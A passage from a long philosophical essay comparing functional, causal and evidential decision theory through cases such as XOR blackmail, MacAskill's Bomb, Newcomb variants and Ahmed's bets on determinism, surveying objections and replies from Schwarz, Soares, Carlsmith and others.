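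Fiona's refusal also depends on her not updating on the letter's arrival. If she updated and set her output to "pay", she would conclude that she had no termites, because someone who would pay gets the letter only when there are none. She would then pay for the same reason as Eve. Carl does update, but he still refuses because he imagines changing only his act, which comes after the letter and so can't affect whether he gets it.

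### Schwarz's objection

To many philosophers, this looks like ignoring the facts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He thinks she should obviously pay, and that it is irrelevant that people who refuse are less likely to be in her position, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In his example, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive the threat. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will happen to her again, so deterring future blackmailers gives her no reason to refuse.

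A commenter called James objected, correctly, that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. This makes Schwarz's case more extreme than it appears. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and his objection requires only that possibility.

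Schwarz also objects, more technically, that Fiona judges refusal by a situation in which she probably never receives a threat and so has nothing to refuse. One normally evaluates an act by considering situations in which the agent performs it. He therefore thinks that FDT's proponents should stop describing their theory as an account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, and say instead that it concerns what would happen if FDT recommended something else.

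In a LessWrong thread, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, the commenter dxu defended FDT by first imagining a superintelligence, Omega, that pays someone $500 if it predicts that she would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. No game takes place, but whether she gets the money depends on how it would have gone. If the story were told from the point of view of the player in that hypothetical game, she wouldn't know that she was hypothetical. According to dxu, the blackmail victim likewise doesn't know whether she is the actual agent or only the one whose response the blackmailer is predicting, and her decision largely determines which she is. She is almost certainly actual if she pays, and very probably hypothetical if she refuses, in which case her refusal spares the actual victim.

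Another participant in the thread raised two difficulties. If the idea is that the blackmailer's forecast contains a conscious simulation of the victim, this is often false, because a blackmailer might just notice that someone looks nervous. And if it is true, CDT may already recommend refusing, since a simulated victim who refuses causes the blackmailer to leave the real one alone. How sure the victim must be that she is the simulation before CDT recommends refusing depends on the stakes. Suppose she cares only about the real victim's losses and expects the real victim to pay if threatened. If the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000, she must be more than 99.9% sure. If the demand is $100 million and the threatened loss is $150 million, she needs to be only a little more than one-third sure. So CDT doesn't always reach FDT's answer, even when the victim might be a simulation.

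But dxu had said that the argument doesn't require a simulation. The participant replied that the victim would then have to wonder whether she exists at all, and she seems to have no room to doubt that she does.

Schwarz replied to dxu in the comments on his own post in May 2020. He was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. The chess example shows that what happens can depend on what someone would do in a situation that never arises, but not that someone who is in such a situation should choose for the sake of the cases in which she isn't. Schwarz denies that she should.

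A different defence in the LessWrong thread doesn't rely on doubting one's own existence. If the blackmailer is perfect, anyone who receives the threat will pay, so refusing would contradict the description of the case. To treat the victim as having a choice, we have to drop part of that description. If we drop the fact that the threat has arrived, two consistent possibilities remain. In one she would pay and receives the threat, and in the other she would refuse and doesn't receive it. The second is plainly better. This defence works well for a perfect blackmailer, but Schwarz's blackmailer can make mistakes, so a victim can receive his threat and refuse without contradicting the description, and she is then ruined.

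Schwarz concedes that his example is "not much of an objection", because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. Critics have since presented a case with higher stakes, in which FDT recommends taking a box even though the agent can see a bomb in it.

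## Taking a box known to contain a bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. FDT recommends that she take Left to avoid the fee.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice between two boxes, Left and Right. If it expected her to take Right, it put a bomb in Left. If it expected her to take Left, it put nothing there. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, the predictor explains that it expected her to take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

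Because of these last details, she has no reputation to protect and no future blackmailer to deter. Carl and Eve, who follow CDT and EDT, pay the $100, but Fiona takes Left.

### The calculation and the principle it breaks

Fiona is certain that the bomb is there. As with the transparent boxes, she asks what her function should return on seeing it, and she takes into account the possibilities in which she never sees it. Let V be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as dying.

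- Suppose her output on seeing the bomb is "Left". The predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she pays nothing. With a probability of 10⁻²⁴ it makes a mistake and she dies. Her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × V.
- Suppose her output is "Right". The predictor almost always foresees this and plants the bomb, and she pays $100. (If it wrongly leaves the box empty, she can take Left for nothing, but this is too unlikely to matter.) Her expected loss is $100.

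Left is better unless V is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If V is $10 million, taking Left costs Fiona 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average, and she would still take Left with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it made fewer than about one mistake in 100,000.

MacAskill thinks this advice breaks a principle that any plausible decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each action should choose the action with the highest utility. He argues that nobody needs expected utility theory to work out what to do in such cases. One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill replies that she is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle would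 cover near-certainty.

One commenter on his essay suspected that the horror of the example was influencing people's judgment too much. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, though they accept larger risks whenever they cross a road. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor make more mistakes. FDT then recommends Left if the predictor is wrong less than about 9% of the time. Fiona would take a box in which she could see a $1,000 fine to avoid paying $100, which is less shocking than taking the bomb but violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly.

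### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulation saw a bomb in Left, and FDT's advice depends on this. If the simulation saw an empty box, the predictor should have expected Left and planted no bomb, because anyone would take an empty box that is free. Fiona, who sees a bomb, can therefore infer that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to the bomb had no influence on the forecast, so she pays the $100 like everybody else. She takes Left only if the simulation saw the bomb too.

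The note is a further problem because an agent who reads a forecast of what she will do next can do the opposite. In the discussion below *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a commenter considers an agent who takes Left if the note predicts Right, and Right if it predicts Left. Whenever the note truthfully reports the prediction, she makes the prediction wrong. So the predictor can't give her truthful notes more often than it makes mistakes, which is once in 10²⁴ cases. A predictor that always leaves a truthful note therefore can't also be as accurate as MacAskill stipulates. The commenter concludes that under almost any fuller description of the notes, FDT would recommend Right.

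The problem goes away if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note, and puts both there only if she would take Right. If a contrary agent would take Left on seeing them, the predictor leaves the box empty, so she has no forecast to defy. Drescher's transparent boxes avoid the same problem in the same way. With this change, the calculation above holds and Fiona takes the box with the bomb, so MacAskill's objection still stands.

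### Other choices that break the principle

Several commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also tells Parfit's hitchhiker not to pay the driver once she is safely in the city.

A commenter who worked at MIRI gave an example with lower stakes. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin. If the agent calls it correctly, she can demand $2, and if she calls it wrongly, she owes $1. Nobody can make her pay, but the predictor pays her winnings only if it predicts that she would have paid if she had lost. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays after losing, so she can't expect to collect when she wins. Someone who pays when she loses makes 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet on average.

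Anyone who thinks these agents should pay out of self-interest has to give up the principle or restrict it. MacAskill can consistently keep it, because he thinks not paying is the right act even though it is good to be the kind of person who pays. But someone can think the hitchhiker should pay the driver without thinking Fiona should take the bomb. The hitchhiker's willingness to pay has already saved her life, whereas Fiona's willingness to take Left has gained her nothing, since it would have saved her $100 only if the predictor had foreseen it. Refusing a blackmailer who has already made the threat is more like Fiona's choice, and people disagree about that case too.

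### Judging a policy by the odds beforehand

Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, defended FDT's advice in comments on MacAskill's essay. He thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents get into it, which he calls its "construction". In Bomb, the construction consists of the forecast, the filling of the box and the predictor's error rate. These determine the probabilities before the agent sees anything, and by those probabilities the best policy is to take Left. Demski compares the critic to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and complains that it was a bad bet. The MIRI commenter similarly imagines someone calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

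MacAskill had anticipated a defence of this kind and offered a counterexample about sandwiches. Someone used to expect that she would prefer avocado, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that if her choice is judged by her earlier beliefs, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. The counterexample fails because, as Demski answers, an updateless agent chooses a response to each thing she might learn. Even judged by her earlier beliefs, choosing hummus if she turns out to prefer it is better than choosing avocado whatever she learns.

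His comparison with the gambler is weaker. The gambler has already placed his bet when the dice fall, and the passengers can't leave a plane in mid-air, but the agent in Bomb hasn't taken either box yet. She is more like a passenger who sees from the gate that the wing is on fire and can still refuse to board.

Demski acknowledges that his standard drops a requirement that game theorists call subgame-optimality, under which a plan must remain the best one at every point the agent might reach. MacAskill is insisting on that requirement in Bomb. Demski's stated aim was to show that FDT does the best thing in a coherent sense, whether or not one agrees with it. He succeeds, but he gives little reason for someone who prefers to judge the choice at the moment it is made to adopt his standard.

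### Whether she might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion* defends taking the bomb much as dxu defended refusing blackmail. MacAskill wrote that the agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. But if the simulation sees what she sees, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her taking Left causes the real box to be empty.

The essay illustrates this with a case called Identical Rooms. Someone wakes in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a fair coin, and can take or leave a box. The box contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Asking her what she should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, since she can't know that it did. The essay treats asking what to do in front of a real bomb as the same mistake.

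In the rooms, the chance of heads is one half whatever she decides, but in Bomb, her chance of being the simulation depends on what she is going to do. If she would take Left, the simulation sees a bomb every time and the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. If she would take Right, both see a bomb, and she is equally likely to be either. So she can be confident that Left is harmless only if she is already confident that she will take it. Someone inclined to take Right has an even chance of being real, and she won't risk her life at those odds to save $100.

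She might also not care about the real agent's $100. A commenter on MacAskill's essay described someone who cares about herself but not her copies. If she is the simulation, the simulation will end when she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she takes Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent her preferences, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in each history is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for giving advice to humans, though not for designing AIs, which don't need such preferences.

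Another participant answered that even this selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter replied that she hadn't done so, and the two agreed that taking Right would then be rational for her.

As in the blackmail case, this defence doesn't work if the predictor predicts without running a simulation, although FDT still recommends Left. One defender of FDT would take Left in MacAskill's version but said that one should take Right if there is no simulation, which contradicts FDT's advice.

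### Commitments and games

Two defences from July 2026 shift attention away from the choice in front of the bomb. One proposes treating FDT as a theory of commitment. Its author leaves the question of which acts are rational to decision theory, and describes commitment theory as the study of how people should force their later selves to be irrational. In the author's retelling of Bomb, an agent who takes the safe box has to spend hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. The agent weeps and reaches for the safe box, but finds that she can't betray the earlier self who accepted the risk. The author says that whether a real person could keep such a commitment is an empirical question.

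The story makes her behaviour easier to understand, but in telling it the author also concedes much of what MacAskill wanted, because the author no longer needs to call her act rational. A commitment can influence only later forecasts. The author thinks this hardly matters in practice, since nobody has yet modelled people closely enough for the timing to make a difference. But the predictor in Bomb has modelled the agent that closely.

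The other defence treats predictors as players in a game. Its author turns Bomb into a case much like mechanical blackmail, in which an extortionist encrypts a company's data only if it expects the company to pay $100. If the extortionist wrongly expects payment from a company that always refuses, the company loses its data. The author sees that rare loss as a drawback of a good policy. Critics and defenders disagree about whether to judge the one bad case or the policy, and the author doesn't think the word "rational" settles who is right.

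This explains why an agent might want such a policy, but it doesn't follow from game theory that she should stick to it. Under subgame perfection, a standard test in game theory, a threat to refuse isn't credible if the player would rather pay once the attack has come. A real company also has to consider future extortionists, whereas MacAskill's agent will never meet anyone again.

### What counts as doing better

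People on both sides claim that their agents do better, and Bomb shows how both can be right. Suppose that 10²⁴ agents of each kind face the predictor:

| | Agents who would take Left | Agents who would take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Number who see a bomb | About 1 | All but about 1 |
| Cost to each agent who sees one | Her life | $100 |
| Total cost | One life | About $10²⁶ |

Among agents who see a bomb, those who take Right do far better, but if one also counts agents who see no bomb, those who would take Left do better. Schwarz prefers to test theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", which amounts to comparing agents who face the same choice. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT by that test, but he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

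MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures. Sometimes they compare the lives of people who follow each theory, and sometimes the average result of facing one dilemma repeatedly. They also write about what an agent achieves in expectation, without specifying the point in time from which to calculate it.

MacAskill suggests that FDT's proponents are mostly looking for the best *decision procedure*, whereas CDT and EDT are *criteria of rightness* for acts. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following advice such as not bringing the queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill argues that if FDT is a decision procedure, it isn't a rival to CDT.

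MacAskill also doubts that FDT would be the best decision procedure. Which procedure is best depends on the world, and if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow anything else. No human brain could do the calculations for any of the three theories at every moment, so the best procedure for a person would consist mostly of rough rules. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a parent would be delighted to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. A parent who could see what a long-dead predictor had put in the boxes, when the daughter couldn't, would hope that she followed CDT and took both.

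### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT wins to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the dilemma at hand. They mean to exclude cases in which a predictor fines people just for following FDT. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness.

Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means subjunctive dependence, a causal theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz vaguely sees a reading on which FDT wins many fair problems in the long run, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

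*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) offers an argument from symmetry for setting unfair problems aside. Its author starts with problems in which predictors can simulate what an agent does but can't reward or punish her for the theory she follows. The agent must also know what kinds of simulation she might be in. Dropping these conditions lets in problems that come in opposite pairs:

| Problem | FDT | CDT |
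|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A million for anyone who follows CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A million for anyone who follows FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor simulates the agent in an ordinary Newcomb's problem without telling her that anything else is at stake. It then gives the real agent a million if the simulation took both boxes, and she can take another thousand. In the Apology, it gives her the million if the simulation took only one. If each problem counts as much as its opposite, the unfair ones cancel out, and only Newcomb's problem affects which decision theory does better.

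The equal weighting is an assumption, since one kind of unfairness might be more common than its opposite. One commenter also objected that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the predictor punishes people who choose the act with the best effects.

Yudkowsky's answer to Joyce's Rachel applies here too, since the predictor rewards a choice that Carl could make as easily as Fiona could. Reversing the problem supports this answer. If a perfect predictor filled box B only for people it expected to take both boxes, Fiona and Carl would each take both and get $1,001,000. A causal theorist can accept all this and still say that it shows only which dispositions earn more money.

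Demski would make fairness precise by considering only single-player games with a complete description of the order of moves. The payoffs in such games depend only on the moves, so nobody can write down an unfair problem. His definition is clear, but he acknowledges that it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts, and these include many of the cases FDT's proponents developed it for.

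### Judging acts and judging people

MacAskill would keep CDT but use it to evaluate characters, rules and dispositions as well as acts, asking which has the best effects. He calls this global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. This could be true if, for instance, the person will play repeatedly or others can tell what she is like. In Bomb, global CDT recommends paying the $100, but it may also recommend having become, before the predictor ran the simulation, someone who would take Left.

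Demski objects that one can also use global CDT to evaluate the output of an algorithm on a particular input. If changing that output would also change the predictor's simulation, the best output in Bomb is "Left". MacAskill's framework then gives both FDT's verdict and its own, and one still has to decide which the agent should act on.

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether a good disposition makes the acts that flow from it rational:

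- David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that it does. A rational person becomes disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate, and she acts rationally when she keeps her side of the bargain, even if she could gain by cheating.
- Derek Parfit disagreed. In one of his examples, a man facing a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. MacAskill dislikes the usual label for this, "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.
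- Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice". A resolute agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else by then.
- Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory tells the agent to act on whichever disposition it would be best to have for the kind of situation she is in. Schwarz thinks that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and Gauthier's, and he criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for mentioning neither.
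- Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset. This is very close to updateless evaluation, and it also leads her to take the bomb.

Schwarz's Procreation case shows how FDT differs from a theory about the agent's own dispositions. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance that he would never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT, he should have children.

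How strong his reason has to be depends on how much he values each outcome. Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children 1 and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended childlessness. Under FDT, having children is worth 1 and not having them is worth (1 − r) × 10, so FDT recommends children if r is above 0.9. A follower of CDT in his place has no children and has a life worth 10. The man's own disposition can't have caused his birth, so a theory that counted only the effects of his disposition would not recommend children either.

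One commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if the father faced exactly the same choice, he too must have had a father who followed FDT, and so on without end. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that the man has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle this easily. Another commenter objected that the comparison gives the follower of CDT a better problem, since his existence doesn't depend on what his own theory recommends. This objection has some merit, because the follower of CDT benefits from having a father who followed FDT, and a father who followed CDT would not have had him. But Schwarz's comparison holds the father fixed, which seems reasonable when the question is what the son should do now.

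### Measuring success

In June 2026 Sjölander criticised both sides for claiming that one theory beats another without defining success. His examples include Joyce's statement that CDT gets Newcomb's problem right and Levinstein and Soares's statement that EDT does. Sjölander argues that the expected values used by EDT and CDT can't settle which theory is better, because they rank acts and each theory would be judged by its own standard. He asks for one measure that applies equally to every theory. As in Newcomb's problem, he uses the policymaker's measure, which is the average utility when a whole population follows the theory.

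Sjölander proves that, by this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct in the ways their theory requires and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition if the predictor responds to the theory itself, and EDT can then do better. Sjölander doesn't assess FDT by name. In Bomb, his measure would favour any theory that recommends Left, as long as the predictor would have responded to the policymaker's change. But the policymaker chooses for everyone before the predictions are made, whereas MacAskill asks what one person should do afterwards.

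Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested the theories against each other in computer simulations where agents played a game many times and those who earned more were more likely to reproduce. In a prisoner's dilemma, the population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, defectors (who represented CDT) and followers of FDT. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. Followers of FDT cooperated only when the signal indicated another follower of FDT. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population.

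When the signal was at most 60% accurate, followers of FDT always defected and spread no faster than the defectors did. They began to take over at about 65% accuracy. They could also invade a population in which CDT started with a large majority, but only if random mutations kept adding more of them.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time, FDT took over quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT took over in three of six runs. In the third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper's causal agents ignored one another's guesses when estimating the average, and he admits that this was a rather shallow version of CDT.

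These results show that FDT can be advantageous when agents can read one another well enough. They don't settle the dispute over Bomb, because Topper's agents reproduce according to their total winnings, so the simulations measure success across cases by design. His games also don't include a rare disaster. If 10,000 agents each faced Bomb's predictor 100 times per generation, it would make about one mistake every 10¹⁸ generations. Agents who would take Left would spread, and deaths from the bomb would almost never affect selection. MacAskill could accept that these agents would spread and still advise the one agent who sees a bomb to pay the $100.

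## Whether an agent controls an output that logic fixes

When Fiona leaves the thousand dollars, pays the driver or takes the box with the bomb, she reasons as if her decision settles what her function returns. An obvious objection is that nobody has that power. The sum of 6288 and 1048 is 7336 whatever anyone wants or does. If Fiona's decision function is a mathematical function, what it returns for her present beliefs, goals and observations is the same kind of fact, and would be true even if she had never lived. A person deciding what to do has to separate what she can affect from what she must take as given, and a mathematical truth seems to be the clearest example of something given. Fiona doesn't yet know what her function returns, but that doesn't give her power over it, just as someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi can't choose what it is.

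Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of this objection, in which a critic might call Fiona deluded because she acts as though she could control abstract functions and events in her past. On this view, she does well in their examples only because they happen to reward her delusion, and there is no reason to expect her to do well elsewhere.

### What "control" might mean

Part of the disagreement is about the word "control". People usually control things by causing changes in them, as someone controls a lamp with its switch. Functional decision theorists don't think Fiona controls her function's output this way, or that she causes the prediction.

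"Control" could also mean only that her choice is good evidence of something, as her cooperation is excellent evidence that her twin cooperates. Functional decision theorists find this meaning too weak. In the smoking lesion problem, abstaining is evidence that one has no lesion, but they deny that anyone controls the lesion by abstaining.

They need a sense in which an agent controls a result because her deliberation is the process that arrives at it. Fiona is comparing her options, and her function returns whichever option this comparison favours. The digit of pi is different because, although anyone can calculate it, it doesn't depend on which digit would be best for anybody. For the same reason, a calculator works out a sum without controlling it. A decision function compares what would follow from each of its possible outputs, so the advantages of an option help to explain why the function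 returns it.

A critic can accept this description and still say that Fiona controls only her own act.

### Fixed in advance and still chosen

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge of delusion by comparing Fiona with Carl. If Carl is deterministic, his act follows from the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature, so he can perform only one act, just as Fiona's function can return only one output. He still does better if he imagines several acts and picks the one with the best results. They argue that any principled objection to saying that Fiona controls her output would also apply to saying that Carl controls his act. They conclude that the idea of control can't help anyone decide between the two theories.

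The comparison refutes the claim that nobody can choose what is already settled, at least for compatibilists, who think that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they do. But it doesn't show that Fiona controls the predictor's forecast. Carl's deliberation causes his arm to move, which gives him a further reason to think that he controls his act. Fiona's deliberation also causes her arm to move, but it has no causal effect on the forecast. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that people control things that were settled in advance, and add that they control only what they cause.

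In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that control extends further. He asks the reader to imagine being a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. The authorities copy the system perfectly, move the copy far away, and show both exactly the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and markers. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever the first system writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the copy's, although no signal could travel between them in time. If someone offered the first system ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail. Carlsmith concludes that the first system controls what its copy writes, and that it should send the million.

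He adds that a causal decision theorist in this position calculates with numbers that nobody should believe. If the system is 99% sure that its copy will take the thousand, CDT values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the thousand at $11,000. But a system that sends the million can expect to receive a million, because its copy will send one too.

The same reasoning applies to the past. If the authorities made the copy on Monday and the system chooses on Friday, the program and its state on Monday already fix what it will choose. Running an untouched copy of the Monday version later would give the same result. Carlsmith distinguishes controlling the past from changing it. A person can change what is in her fridge by replacing the milk with juice, but nobody can make Monday contain first one thing and then another. By choosing on Friday, the system decides what will always have been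 true of Monday. Carlsmith points out that in a deterministic world nobody can change the future in that sense either, yet people still make decisions about it.

A LessWrong commenter on *Can you control the past* objected that Carlsmith rules out too few outcomes. Carlsmith excludes those in which the two systems choose differently, because they are impossible. The commenter argued that one of the two outcomes in which the systems choose alike is also impossible, because the authorities have already copied a particular program and only one of those outcomes is consistent with it.

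This is true, but the system can't use it. It can tell that the choices will match without knowing what they will be, but it can't find out which matching outcome is possible until it finishes deliberating. It has to leave both open while it deliberates. However, this answer depends on what the system knows during deliberation, and an evidential decision theorist could also give it. Carlsmith says that his remarks about determinism seem friendly to EDT.

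### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Replying to an unnamed correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, Soares gives a more ambitious account of what deciding achieves. A deterministic agent will take only one of the options it considers, so a complete enough description of the agent and its surroundings would contradict all the others. Soares thinks this is how decision-making works, rather than a problem for it. Writing a program that models the result of each action and outputs the best action makes it contradictory for the program to output a worse one. Similarly, a programmer writes tax software so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is one that completes the tax return.

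He illustrates this with the cosmic ray case, in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100. The statement that the agent takes the $100 only if a ray has struck her can be true of Eve, but not of Carl or Fiona, because the way they decide makes it false. They therefore avoid the bad situation it describes.

In XOR Blackmail, the case of the termite letter, the agent's decision determines which combinations of letter and termites are possible, but not whether she has termites. If she would refuse to pay, a letter without termites is impossible. To discover this, the predictor has to work out what she would do if she held the letter in a house without termites. Soares's summary is that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that her response in a situation that never occurs can affect what does occur, as in dxu's chess example.

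The correspondent accepted that FDT is best as judged before the letter arrives, but thought that once it has arrived, someone who cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares's account doesn't remove that disagreement. It explains well why an agent can sensibly deliberate about options that turn out to be impossible, but Soares himself says that causal decision theorists deliberate about such options too. He thinks the two sides differ over which impossibilities to imagine.

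Talk of contradictions also applies only to perfect predictors, as Schwarz's fallible blackmailer showed. Soares notes that XOR Blackmail works about as well with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, but then the agent's refusal makes a letter without termites unlikely but not contradictory.

### Does Carl imagine impossible things?

Yudkowsky and Soares think causal decision theorists cannot fairly object to impossible suppositions, because they make them too. When a perfect predictor has left Carl, a causal decision theorist, with only $1,000, he says that he would have got nothing by taking one box. He is supposing that the perfect predictor made a mistake, as with the termite letter.

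They also made a stronger charge, that causal decision theorists imagine an agent's body acting differently while her decision function behaves as before. It appeared in the version of their paper that Schwarz refereed, and he quotes it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz asks who ever said that. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines her decision function returning "one box" and her body obeying it. He doesn't imagine it returning "both boxes" while she, in complete control of her body, takes one box anyway. He says the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly don't require this, and Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

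Schwarz is right about this charge. The phrase "her decision function" can refer to whichever function the agent has. She might have had a different one, and imagining this involves no contradiction. A contradiction arises only if one keeps the same mathematical function and changes what it returns. Fiona does this, but Carl does not have to.

Carl's mistaken predictor is harder to dismiss. If "perfect" means only that the predictor has never been wrong, it could still be wrong this time. But if the predictor deduces Carl's act from the past state of the world and deterministic laws, then to imagine Carl acting differently while the prediction stays the same, one has to suppose that the past was different, that the laws were different, or that Carl didn't do what the past and the laws entailed he would do.

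### Betting on the past and on the laws

Every act in a deterministic world raises this difficulty, with or without a predictor. *Decision-making under determinism*, a post on Schwarz's blog, describes it as a conflict between the distant past and the laws of nature, both of which causal decision theorists want to hold fixed. An agent's choice affects neither, but if she holds both fixed, they entail what she will do, and she cannot consider doing anything else. Lewis's usual solution was to hold the past fixed and allow a small violation of the laws, a "small miracle", just before the act.

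Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT, has constructed bets that exploit this solution. In the version by Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, an agent who is certain of determinism must raise her arm or leave it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together entail that she leaves it down. Her choice wins or loses money as follows:

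| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

CDT holds P fixed because she has no causal influence on it. With P fixed, raising her arm is better by $9 whether P is true or false. But P is true exactly when she leaves her arm down, so she wins $1 if she leaves it down and loses $1 if she raises it. Ahmed and Kment both think she should leave it down. Fiona would also leave her arm down if she took P to depend on what her function returns.

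Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, is inclined to raise his arm. To him the case looks like Newcomb's problem, with a fact about the distant past in place of the prediction. He also suspects that the way people tell the story affects their judgement. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching the agent's arm, the payoff depends on her act, which everybody agrees she controls.

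A companion case troubles him more. A scientist has overwhelming evidence for a deterministic system of laws, L, and must either endorse it or deny it. She wants only to tell the truth, so she should obviously endorse it. But suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and her denial would have been true. So denying L never turns out worse for her than endorsing it, however strong her evidence.

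In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) offer causal decision theorists two solutions. They can take the question to be about whether L holds in the actual world, so that imagining a different act doesn't change the answer. Or they can admit impossible worlds, in which the actual past and laws entail that the scientist endorses L, yet she denies it. L is still true in such a world, so her denial is false and she does better to endorse L.

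Schwarz mentions that he once suggested using impossible worlds himself, but he now leans towards saying that there is no fact about what one should do in either of Ahmed's cases. So his rebuttal of Yudkowsky and Soares holds for the standard versions of CDT, though some defenders of CDT do imagine impossibilities. They imagine physical impossibilities, in which an agent does what the past and the laws of nature rule out. They don't have to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than what it returns. Gallow has developed an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Schwarz explains why he isn't convinced in another blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

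Unlike Lewis, Cian Dorr holds that the past would have been slightly different. An agent who uses such conditionals leaves her arm down. Schwarz objects that P would then be true if she left it down, but not *because* she did, and nobody could praise her for bringing it about. The same objection applies to Fiona and the full box. Fiona can answer that her act and the prediction both reflect the result of her deliberation, but a critic will ask why that gives her credit for the prediction.

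### Causal theories that give up some outcomes

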